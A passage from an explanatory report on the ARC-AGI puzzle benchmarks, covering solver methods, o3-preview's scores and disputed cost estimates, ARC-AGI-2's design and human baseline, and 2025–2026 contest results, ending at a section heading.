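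The two kinds are easy to combine. The software runs the programs on the demonstrations, and if any program fits them all, it uses that program's answer. Otherwise it uses the predicted grid. In a larger version that started from 160 hand-written programs, induction solved 38% of the public tasks, transduction with test-time training solved 43%, and the combination solved 56.75%.

Chollet and colleagues conclude that only systems that combine program writing with direct grid prediction can compete for the top score, since the best entries that used one alone reached about 40%. They count the ARChitects among the teams that combined them, but the ARChitects' system, as Franzen and colleagues describe it, only predicts grids, and it scored 53.5%. Better test-time training also narrows the difference between the approaches. Akyürek and colleagues found that Li's grid-predicting model originally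 solved 42.2% of the tasks that the program-writing model could solve, and that it solved 73.5% of them with their own version of test-time training.

In *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, which ARC Prize awarded third place among the papers, Bonnet and Macfarlane describe a network that represents a puzzle's rule as a list of numbers instead of code. At test time the network's weights stay fixed, and a search adjusts the list until the network reproduces the demonstration outputs. The network then applies the same list to the test input. Unlike Wind's program search, this method needs no hand-written language of grid operations.

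Li and colleagues also compared their models with people, sorting the public tasks into five groups by how many people had solved them. The models did better than people on the hardest group and worse on the easiest. A model and a person with the same overall score may therefore be good at different things, so it is risky to assume that the model has the person's other abilities.

### The gap between public and hidden tasks

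Akyürek's and Li's teams entered a joint system on the leaderboard for larger computing budgets. It scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set, slightly above the human average of 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues had measured on those tasks. On the semi-private set it scored 47.5%.

Chollet and colleagues treat a gap of more than ten points between these sets as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system is better suited to the tasks its developers could see than to new ones. The gap here is 15.3 points. With 400 tasks in one set and 100 in the other, its standard error is between five and six points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

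Harder semi-private tasks could also explain the drop, but Berman's program search lost only five points between the same two sets, and Greenblatt's gained one. Akyürek and colleagues also acknowledge that they used 80 of the public tasks to choose their settings, and that the underlying Llama models may have seen public tasks during training. Some overfitting therefore seems likely.

The ARChitects had a similar gap on different task sets. One of their models solved 72.5 of 100 public tasks that they had kept out of its fine-tuning, while their best models scored 53.5% on the contest's private tasks and 56.5% in a run that finished after the deadline. Fine-tuning on the answers can't explain the higher public score. The private tasks may be harder, and the time limit must have lowered the contest score. The team could also look at the public tasks while designing the system, which is the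 problem Chollet's idea of developer-aware generalisation addresses.

The 47.5% score is the better estimate of how the joint system would do on new puzzles. The claim that it matched the average person is based only on public tasks.

### No lasting skill

Akyürek and colleagues discard the adapter after every task, so their system starts each one with the same weights and retains nothing it learned from earlier tasks. Keeping one adapter for all tasks would not fix this, because a shared adapter solved 22 tasks instead of 29. The researchers suspect that ARC tasks look so alike in format that training on one interferes with training on another. Sharing an adapter improved results on BIG-Bench Hard, where written instructions clearly distinguish the tasks.

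The ARChitects' contest entry did share an adapter across about 50 puzzles, but it trained on all of them together before answering any, so it did not build on earlier successes either. Li and colleagues list the same limitation for their system. Its ability comes from the 160 hand-written programs and does not grow as it solves new puzzles. They suggest that a future version could use each solved puzzle to generate new practice material.

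Chollet's definition does not penalise a system for forgetting what it learned from a task after finishing it. A high score from one of these systems is therefore evidence that, after extensive practice on similar puzzles, it can adapt to a new grid puzzle in a few minutes, but not that it becomes more capable as it works.

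## What OpenAI's o3 scored and what the computation cost

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming contests, but its result on ARC-AGI-1 was modest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 18% on the semi-private tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-4o and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model and answered about fourteen times as fast.

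On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7% on the same 100 tasks, and 87.5% with far more computation. This model never went on sale. The following April, OpenAI released a different model under the name o3, and ARC Prize now calls the December model o3-preview.

### What 171 times the computation bought

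ARC Prize tested o3-preview with six samples, or complete attempts, per task and again with 1,024. Computation is measured here in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public evaluation tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens for the semi-private tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
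| Tokens per semi-private sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The samples were equally long in both runs, so the extra computation went into making more of them. The number of samples rose from six to 1,024, a factor of about 171, or 7.4 doublings. The score rose by 11.8 points, or roughly 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt's program search had gained about three points per doubling, but it started from a much lower score, with more tasks left to solve. On both sets of tasks, the additional samples cut o3-preview's failures by about half.

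Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* argues that a hundred tasks are too few for strong conclusions. The standard error is about 4.3 points for the lower score and 3.3 for the higher one. The 87.5% result is therefore within one standard error of 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize (for which o3-preview was ineligible), and the model might well have scored below 85% on another hundred tasks of the same difficulty. The gain from extra samples is more certain, since both runs used the same tasks and the score on the public tasks also rose, by 8.7 points. But the true gain per doubling could plausibly be below one point or above two.

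Most of the improvement over o1 came before any of this extra sampling. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists the full version of o1 at 20.5%, 31% and 35% for its three levels of effort, which used an average of 7,000, 13,000 and 22,000 tokens per task. If that trend had continued to 56,000 tokens, o1 would have scored in the forties, and six samples instead of one might have added a few points. This rough estimate, based on three settings of one model, leaves a gap of about 25 points that longer reasoning does not explain. That gap must come from differences between the models, including their training data.

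o3 may differ from earlier models partly in its ability to read a grid. *o3, Oh My*, a round-up of reactions to the announcement, quotes Mikel Bober-Irizar, who found that language models do much worse on larger grids, although people do not. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. He thought o3 was the first model to handle grids of ARC's usual size reliably. If so, some of the jump in scores came from better perception of the puzzles rather than better reasoning.

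Even with 1,024 samples, o3-preview failed about 34 of the 400 public tasks, including some that are easy for people. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) describes one that requires drawing lines between single blue squares and turning every rectangle the lines cross blue. Chollet called the overall result "a genuine breakthrough", but cited such failures as a reason to think that o3 was not AGI. ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of the cheap Kaggle entries could by then score 81% on the private set. A score around 80% was therefore not new, but no single general-purpose model had reached one before o3-preview.

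### Three prices for the same run

The published cost of the same 1,024-sample run was first about $3,400 per task, then about $34,000, then $4,560. ARC Prize calculates the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by a price per token. Because o3-preview had no price of its own, ARC Prize used the price of another OpenAI model, and it has twice changed which model it uses.

| Price list | Used from | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
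|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro | March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro | December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The six-sample run used 33.5 million tokens, which at $60 per million cost $2,010, or about $20 for each of the 100 tasks. At first ARC Prize gave a dollar figure only for this run and wrote that the larger one had used about 172 times as much computation. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) puts the larger run at $346,000, which matches the six-sample run's cost multiplied by 172.

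In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's co-founder, thought o1-pro was a closer match "due to amount of test-time compute used", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The switch produced an estimate of $30,000 per puzzle, which was widely repeated, for instance in Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025).

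That figure may count the samples twice. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI cites a report that o1-pro runs several attempts in parallel and returns the most common answer. If o1-pro's price per token is higher to cover those hidden attempts, multiplying it by the 5.7 billion tokens, which already include every sample, would overstate the cost. OpenAI hasn't explained how it set the price, so this remains a suspicion.

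Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* links the new estimate to the disappearance of the 87.5% result from the leaderboard, where ARC Prize shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. But even at o1's price, the 1,024-sample run cost 34 times that limit.

Whether the six-sample run met the leaderboard's $10,000 limit depends on which model's price is used. The limit covered the public and semi-private tasks together. At o1's price, the two sets cost about $8,700, and o3-preview took first place. At o3-pro's price they would cost about $11,600, and at o1-pro's about $87,000, both over the limit.

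ARC Prize also left one row of its current table out of the last update. That row lists the six-sample run on the public tasks at $66,772, or $167 per task. This is ten times the $6,677 that Willison recorded on announcement day, so it still uses o1-pro's price. At $80 per million tokens, the row's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880, or about $22 per task. The table therefore makes a public task look six times as expensive as a semi-private one.

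The 1,024-sample run on the public tasks used 9.5 billion tokens, or about 23,000 per sample, while the six-sample public run used about 46,000 per sample. On the semi-private set, both runs used the same number of tokens per sample. Willison estimated the cost of the larger public run by multiplying $6,677 by 172, which gives about $1.15 million, but at the same price per token, 9.5 billion tokens would cost only $570,000. ARC Prize does not explain the difference.

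Later claims about falling costs have the same problems. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* repeats OpenAI's statement that this cost about 390 times less than o3-preview. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* puts the older model's cost at roughly $4,500 per task, so the comparison uses o3-pro's price. The reduction would be about 290-fold at o1's price and about 2,900-fold at o1-pro's. The cost fell a great deal, but multiples from mid-2025 and 2026 articles can't be compared without checking which price each writer used.

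None of the three prices shows what OpenAI spent on electricity and hardware. Sample and token counts are more reliable than dollar figures for comparing o3-preview with another system. Still, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, and o3-preview cost several times that at all three prices, even with only six samples.

### The dispute over how it worked

OpenAI has not published how o3-preview solved ARC tasks. In ARC Prize's report, Chollet suggested, labelling the idea speculation, that the model searched through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps much as Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero searches through possible moves. AlphaZero estimates which positions are promising and explores those further. Chollet's idea was that o3-preview would explore steps of reasoning in ordinary language, with a second model judging which were worth continuing. He thought such a search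 would explain why one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens.

On this account, o3-preview is a program search like Greenblatt's and Berman's, except that its programs are in English instead of Python. Chollet pointed out that software cannot check a chain of reasoning in English by running it, as it can a Python program, so another model has to judge the reasoning and may judge it wrongly on unfamiliar puzzles.

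Lambert thought tree search was unnecessary to explain the numbers. Dividing 57 million tokens among 1,024 separate samples gives about 56,000 tokens each, a plausible length for one model writing from beginning to end. Software could then choose the most common answer. People suspected special machinery because a single chain of 57 million tokens would be far beyond what any model could write. Lambert found no evidence beyond hearsay that OpenAI had added tree search.

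Statements by OpenAI's staff fit this simpler account. Nat McAleese described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to good results. He wrote that o3 came from scaling up that training. But he applied "just" to o1, and he did not explicitly rule out a search in o3.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives more detail, though about programming problems rather than ARC. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, OpenAI built a system around a version of o1. The system generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped them by their behaviour on test inputs, and ranked the groups using a learned quality score and penalties for failed tests. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points.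 An early version of o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems under the same limit, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. For o3, OpenAI generated 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

The early o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. On hard problems it often wrote a slow but simple solution, ran it on small cases, and compared the results with its faster program's. This is a kind of search, but the model does it within its written reasoning rather than under the direction of a separate program. A model could similarly propose a rule for an ARC puzzle, work through a demonstration, and start again if the rule fails. The two accounts are therefore similar, but they differ over whether anything outside the model chose which lines of reasoning to continue.

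It is also unclear how the ARC samples were combined into an answer. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reports that OpenAI told the organisers to set the number of samples separately from the reasoning effort. Mitchell's understanding is that the most common answer was chosen. An example with invented numbers shows why such a vote might need so many samples. Suppose a model draws the right grid in 30% of its samples, and no single wrong grid appears in more than 10%. In six samples, the right grid will appear at most once about 42% of the time, and may then lose to a wrong one. In 1,024 samples, it will appear about 300 times, and the most common wrong grid about 100 times at most. But if the model draws a wrong grid more often than the right one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose a wrong grid.

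If o3-preview chose its answers by voting, its individual attempts usually failed on the tasks it solved with 1,024 samples but not with six. A commenter in the forum discussion *o3* draws this conclusion and sees a lot of brute force in it. The same discussion includes the reply that six samples were enough to beat o1 by a wide margin.

Lambert's explanation is more likely because it needs no hidden component and because independent samples would naturally have the same average length in both semi-private runs. ARC Prize's January 2025 table lists o3-preview's method as "search + sampling", but ARC Prize acknowledges in the accompanying article that the description of OpenAI's systems is speculative.

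The dispute matters because Pfister and Jud rely on Chollet's guess about o3's method. They argue that o3 succeeded by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, and therefore not through intelligence. This conclusion is no more certain than the guess. Their point about the test itself does not depend on how o3 worked. An ARC solver can check any number of rules against the demonstrations before it answers, whereas pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. Success through repeated trials on ARC would therefore not carry over to problems where each trial has consequences.

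### Training on the public puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easier tasks, so ARC Prize's chart labelled the model "tuned". Rythm Garg of OpenAI denied the label's implication that this was a special version prepared for the test. Garg wrote that the puzzles were a tiny part of the model's training data and that OpenAI did no further training on ARC afterwards.

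The rules allowed this, since the organisers publish the training set for that purpose. The ARChitects had used several hundred thousand puzzle examples. OpenAI also did little to adapt the prompt. Brandon McKinzie, who wrote it, said he had chosen a format that looked clean. The instruction was to "find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid". Greenblatt's prompts for GPT-4o had been far more elaborate.

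Nobody has published a score for the same model trained without the 300 puzzles, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the 75.7%, or how much of that score reflects learning during the test rather than before it.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, together with a smaller model, o4-mini. ARC Prize tested both within a week and published the scores in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025):

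| Model and reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| o3, low | 41% | 1.9% |
| o3, medium | 53% | 2.9% |
| o4-mini, low | 21% | 1.6% |
| o4-mini, medium | 42% | 2.3% |

At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven as wrong. At high effort, it answered only 37 tasks, 82% of them correctly, and ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. The answers that came back first were more often right, and the missing tasks tended to be ones that models also failed at lower effort, so the 37 were unusually easy.

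ARC Prize's testing software had waited for each complete answer over a single connection, which timed out when the model reasoned for a long time. By mid-2025, ARC Prize had a score of 60.8% for o3 at high effort, at $0.50 per task. Taking the 82% at face value would have overestimated the model by about 21 points.

The released o3 scored about 15 points less than o3-preview with six samples, at a small fraction of the price. OpenAI confirmed that the two models were different, so the gap does not show that the December result was wrong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the released model was smaller and had a different architecture. It could also process images, used less computation per answer, and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI said that it had not trained this model directly on ARC, although the training data may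 have included public puzzles from the internet. Because so much changed, the drop can't be attributed to the missing ARC training or to any other single cause. The scores behind Bengio's warning came from o3-preview, which the public never got to use.

The released o3 did hardly better than much simpler systems on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that had come out in March. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists o3 at 3.0% with medium effort, the ARChitects' 2024 entry at 2.5%, and Wind's 2020 program search at 1.6%. The benchmark's designers generally do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, since a few lucky matches can produce them. o3 later reached 6.5% at high effort.

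## ARC-AGI-2 and the reporting of cost per task

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after o3-preview's results on the older test. The designers had begun work on it in late 2021, long before o3, when the best programs still failed most ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that presents the new tasks, describes several faults in the old ones, including that brute-force search could solve about half of the private tasks and that nobody had tested a large group of ordinary people on them.

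The scores had also revealed a little about the private tasks. Every contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and the organisers gave out about 10,000 scores over those years. If a team's score rose after it changed its program, the team learned that the change probably helped on the hidden tasks. Over thousands of entries, teams could fit their programs to those tasks without seeing them. The organisers therefore showed teams only their semi-private scores during the 2025 contest, and calculated the private scores once, after it closed.

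### The new puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid format, the ten colours and the two permitted attempts. It has 1,000 public training tasks and public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. The designers removed from the evaluation sets every task that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved. The new tasks generally have larger grids and more objects, and ARC Prize (2025) designed many of them around three things that reasoning models did badly: interpreting symbols, combining rules, and applying a rule differently depending on context.

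Task e3721c99 is an example of the first. Its grid contains shapes with different numbers of holes, and coloured rectangles that also have holes. The rectangles are a key. If the red rectangle has two holes, for example, every shape with two holes should be red. In the older task 0ca9ddb6, a solver only had to notice that red cells get yellow corners. Here it has to notice that one part of the grid shows how to colour another. The models that ARC Prize tested looked for symmetries and mirror images but did not assign any meaning to the rectangles.

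Other tasks combine rules. In 898e7135, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole that has its shape. In cbebaa4b, the position of each object depends on where the previous ones went, so the solver must place them in order. In b5ca7ac4, the rule depends on context, because the colour of each shape's outline determines which side of the grid it stacks on.

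The extra steps also make these tasks hard for brute-force search, because of combinatorial explosion.

The designers matched the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. On its *ARC-AGI-2* page, ARC Prize says that a system's scores on the three sets should also be within a point of each other unless it has overfitted. That is too strict, because a score near 50% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and a system could easily score several points higher on one set by luck.

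### How people did

The designers tested candidate tasks on 407 people in San Diego, in 90-minute sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. Each person received $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 for each task solved. Tasks took 2.7 minutes on average to complete, whereas people could often solve an ARC-AGI-1 task almost instantly. Neither occupation nor experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted how well someone did.

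ARC Prize's launch table lists two human scores on ARC-AGI-2, 100% and 60%. The 100% means that at least two people solved each task within two attempts. The 60% is the average score, and no individual is reported to have scored 100%. The 100% isn't comparable to the 98% listed beside it for ARC-AGI-1, though the pairing makes the new test look slightly easier for people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 98% was the score of one person who attempted every private task.

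The same article estimates that the average on the semi-private tasks was 53% or lower, because about 4.8 people solved each task and nine or ten had usually tried it. It also notes that some very hard tasks must have passed the two-person rule by chance. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two will succeed.

Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they could earn more by leaving a hard task and moving on. The designers counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so abandoned tasks lowered the average. People who kept trying would probably have scored higher, which makes the 60% average a poor estimate of what an ordinary person can solve.

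ARC Prize also reported that human performance cost $17 per task. It did not publish the calculation, but the study's totals give a similar figure. People solved an average of 16 test inputs per session, so the participation fee was between $7 and $9 per solved input. A task had about 1.4 test inputs. Multiplying by 1.4 and adding the $5 reward gives roughly $15 to $18 per solved task. Most of the $17 therefore went to paying people to attend in person. ARC Prize thinks the true minimum is between $2 and $5.

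### Scores and costs at launch

ARC Prize announced that it would report a measure of efficiency with every score from then on. It chose money because both people and computers have a price. These were the first results:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | about 4% | $200 |
| o1-pro | about 50% | about 1% | $200 |
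| The ARChitects' 2024 entry | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 35% | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |

Both $200 figures are based on o1-pro's price. ARC Prize estimated o3-preview's 4% score from old tasks it had reused in the new test, and guessed that far more computation might raise the score to between 15% and 20%.

People did almost as well on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, while every AI system's score fell to nearly zero. This contrast was partly a result of how the designers chose the tasks. They removed tasks that programs had already solved, wrote new ones around the known weaknesses of reasoning models, and kept only those that at least two people could solve. The low scores showed real weaknesses in the models, but did not show that those weaknesses would last.

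### Reading the chart

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system as a point, with cost per task on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, so the best systems are at the top left. It also connects the points for a single model at different levels of reasoning, and these lines usually flatten as the model reasons for longer.

In ARC Prize tests run by June 2025, OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.83 per task, and o3-pro scored 4.9% at $7.55. On a plot of score against cost, the point for o3 is higher and further left, so it was the better choice on both measures. The difference in score is only two tasks out of 120 and could be chance, but o3-pro clearly cost about nine times as much.

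Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6% at $1.93 per task in the same tests. It scored two percentage points higher than o3 but cost $1.10 more per task, and the chart doesn't show whether that improvement is worth the money. Systems like these two, which no other system on the chart beats on both cost and score, form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and progress means moving that frontier toward higher scores and lower costs.

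ARC Prize argued that a score without a cost is "marketing, not science", because anyone can raise accuracy by paying for more samples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found costs for only ten systems, or 12% of the papers it covered. ARC Prize's own summary table of results omitted costs in late 2026, though some of its pages on individual models included them.

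### The 2025 contest

ARC Prize 2025 ran on Kaggle from March to November and offered $700,000 for a score of 85%. The first-place team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private tasks, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%.

NVARC was a team of two researchers at NVIDIA, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. They started from the ARChitects' 2024 method, including its test-time training, and added a great deal of artificial training data. NVIDIA reports that the team's language model had four billion weights, half as many as the one the ARChitects had used. The ARChitects had switched to a masked-diffusion model, which starts with the output cells hidden and fills them in over several passes, whereas their earlier model had to fill in the top-left corner before working out the rest of the grid.

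ARC Prize lists the cost of NVARC's entry as $0.20 per task. Each entry had to attempt 240 tasks and could use four processors for 12 hours, which is about $50 of computing time, or $0.21 per task. Any entry that used all its time would therefore cost roughly the same, so the $0.20 figure does not distinguish NVARC from its rivals.

### Very small networks

Some of the contest's prize-winning papers described networks thousands of times smaller than commercial language models. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won the first paper prize, has seven million weights. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

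The Tiny Recursive Model stores the puzzle, its current answer, and a list of numbers that works as a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times, using all three, and then uses the scratchpad to revise the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times with the same small network, so later cycles can correct mistakes in earlier answers. This repetition gives the model depth, which a large model gets from many layers of different weights.

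CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is even smaller, with 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains only on that puzzle. Training searches for the shortest description from which the network can reproduce the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a short description has to capture the rule instead of listing the cells. AlexNot relies on the same principle but searches for a program. CompressARC scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2, and took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

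The Tiny Recursive Model scored 8%, slightly above the 6.5% that o3 had scored a few months earlier, even though it cannot read a sentence and o3 could write software and answer questions about chemistry. Scores at that level showed almost nothing about a system's other abilities.

### Refinement loops and the commercial models of late 2025

The organisers called 2025 the year of the refinement loop. A refinement loop produces a candidate solution, tests it, uses the result to improve it, and repeats. Greenblatt's corrections and Berman's evolving programs work this way. So does test-time training, if one treats the model's weights as the program being improved.

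Most of these loops start afresh on each puzzle, but SOAR, a prize-winning system by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, retains what it learns. It uses a language model to search for programs, then trains the model on those attempts to improve later searches. SOAR reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-written grid language.

The most expensive loops used commercial models. The company Poetiq wrote software that asks a model for code to solve a puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. The software then combines several independent runs, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains. On ARC-AGI-2, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31, or 38 times as much. Critics objected that the software was made for ARC, and Poetiq answered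 that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was not.

The leading models were improving quickly without such software. The table combines scores from ARC Prize (2025) and the two articles already mentioned with the GPT-5.1 result in *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025):

| System, around the end of 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 17.6% | $1.17 |
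| NVARC (private tasks) | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.6% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |

GPT-5.2 scored within about a point of Poetiq's result at a sixteenth of the cost. ARC Prize had predicted that AI companies would eventually build general refinement loops into their own services. It is unknown whether OpenAI did this with GPT-5.2, but the effect for a buyer was the same. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 1.3 points higher than GPT-5.2, a difference of fewer than two tasks, at eight times the cost.

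### ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

In January 2026, the organisers wrote that AI needed only better engineering to reach the 85% accuracy required for the Grand Prize, but would need new scientific ideas to match human efficiency. They were right about accuracy, as ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026, GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6 at 95.0% in September. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% on 17 November, equivalent to failing five of 120 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8% that month.

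ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models. Ten entries in the table share a score of 98.5%, probably because they all fail the same one or two tasks. ARC-AGI-2 still distinguishes weaker models. Reflection's Beam 1.0, for example, scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in October 2026 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

These results also help explain why people averaged only 60%. The article on the human baseline suggested that the tasks might be difficult, or that many of them might have several equally good answers, so even a perfect solver would often miss the intended one. Its author predicted that no system would ever pass 95%. GPT-6.2 did, which counts strongly against the second explanation, although a model trained on the public tasks might have learned which kinds of answer the designers prefer.

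The cost per task fell as scores rose. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.04 per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. That score was higher than GPT-5.2's seven months earlier, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won the offline contest with 91.25% on the private tasks. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls this the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% and that all the winning programs are public. The gap between the best offline entry and the best commercial result fell from about 30 points to less than five in a year. A network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is higher than NVARC's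 winning score in 2025, and the network has about a fiftieth as many weights as NVARC's.

### What a price leaves out

At $0.04 per task, the DeepSeek model costs about 400 times less than the people in San Diego. Even at $2 per task, ARC Prize's lowest realistic price for a person, the model would be 50 times cheaper. If cost per task measured efficiency as Chollet defined it in 2019, machines would already be far ahead of people, only months after the organisers wrote that this needed new science.

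Chollet's formula divides skill and difficulty by the sum of priors (what a system knew beforehand) and experience (what it had to be shown). The formula does not include computation. Cost per task measures the computation used to answer but leaves out whatever the developers did before the test.

Two small systems show why it matters whether a cost per task includes training. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network with 150 million weights that scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks for $0.0007 each, and presents this as a record for cost efficiency. The price covers 0.85 seconds on a rented processor. It excludes training, which used the public tasks, several collections of ARC-like puzzles and other examples that the developers gathered privately. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half and scored 44% on the same tasks. The 67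 cents includes training and works out at $0.0017 per task, which is more than twice the *BDH-CQ* price without training.

CompressARC is an even clearer case. It does badly on a cost chart because it needs 20 minutes per puzzle, over a thousand times as long as BDH-CQ. But it learns only from the puzzle it is solving. Its experience, in Chollet's sense, is a handful of grids, and its priors are mostly the symmetries that its designers built into the network. Nobody can calculate the 2019 formula exactly for either system, but CompressARC may well score higher.

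The price per task also leaves out human work. AlexNot solves puzzles for $0.000035 each because Case and Danger wrote its pattern detectors by hand, and the chart does not count their time. For large commercial models, the price leaves out training data. Outsiders do not know how many ARC-like puzzles a model such as GPT-6.2 was trained on, and a model trained on a million of them can solve the next one cheaply.

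The cost per task can also change for reasons unrelated to the solver, as when ARC Prize changed its estimate for o3-preview by a factor of ten. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that its system cost $38.99 per task on the semi-private set and $19.69 on the public one, with no change to the method. Its developers attribute most of the difference to failed requests to OpenAI's servers. Even in the cheaper run, 84% of requests to GPT-5.2 failed, and they think the failure rate may have been higher in the semi-private run.

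*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports a system that scored 57.5% for $0.25 per task, about a hundredth of what Berman's 2024 method cost for a slightly lower score. The paper sensibly warns that this comparison is only rough because the two systems were tested under different conditions. The hundredfold difference in cost is probably still real, but a twofold difference may be due only to the price list used or a bad connection.

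## Whether a higher score shows more efficient learning

The rise in ARC scores would be worrying if it meant that models now need less practice to learn something new, because such models might pick up dangerous skills that nobody had trained them in. But if scores rose because developers trained their models on more ARC-like puzzles, the rise is little evidence of improvement in any other skill. The percentage score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Chollet's formula could help distinguish them because it divides skill by priors and experience, but nobody has measured those for a commercial model.

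An experiment from November 2026 shows how much experience alone can raise a score. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new ARC-like puzzles and trained VARC, a small network with 18 million weights, only on these. VARC got 17.6% of the test grids right with three demonstrations of each puzzle, and 77.4% with 24. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight language models tested, got 63.5% with three demonstrations. VARC's 77.4% doesn't show that it learned more efficiently than Qwen3.5-27B, because it had eight times as many demonstrations of each puzzle.

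### What developers supply before the test

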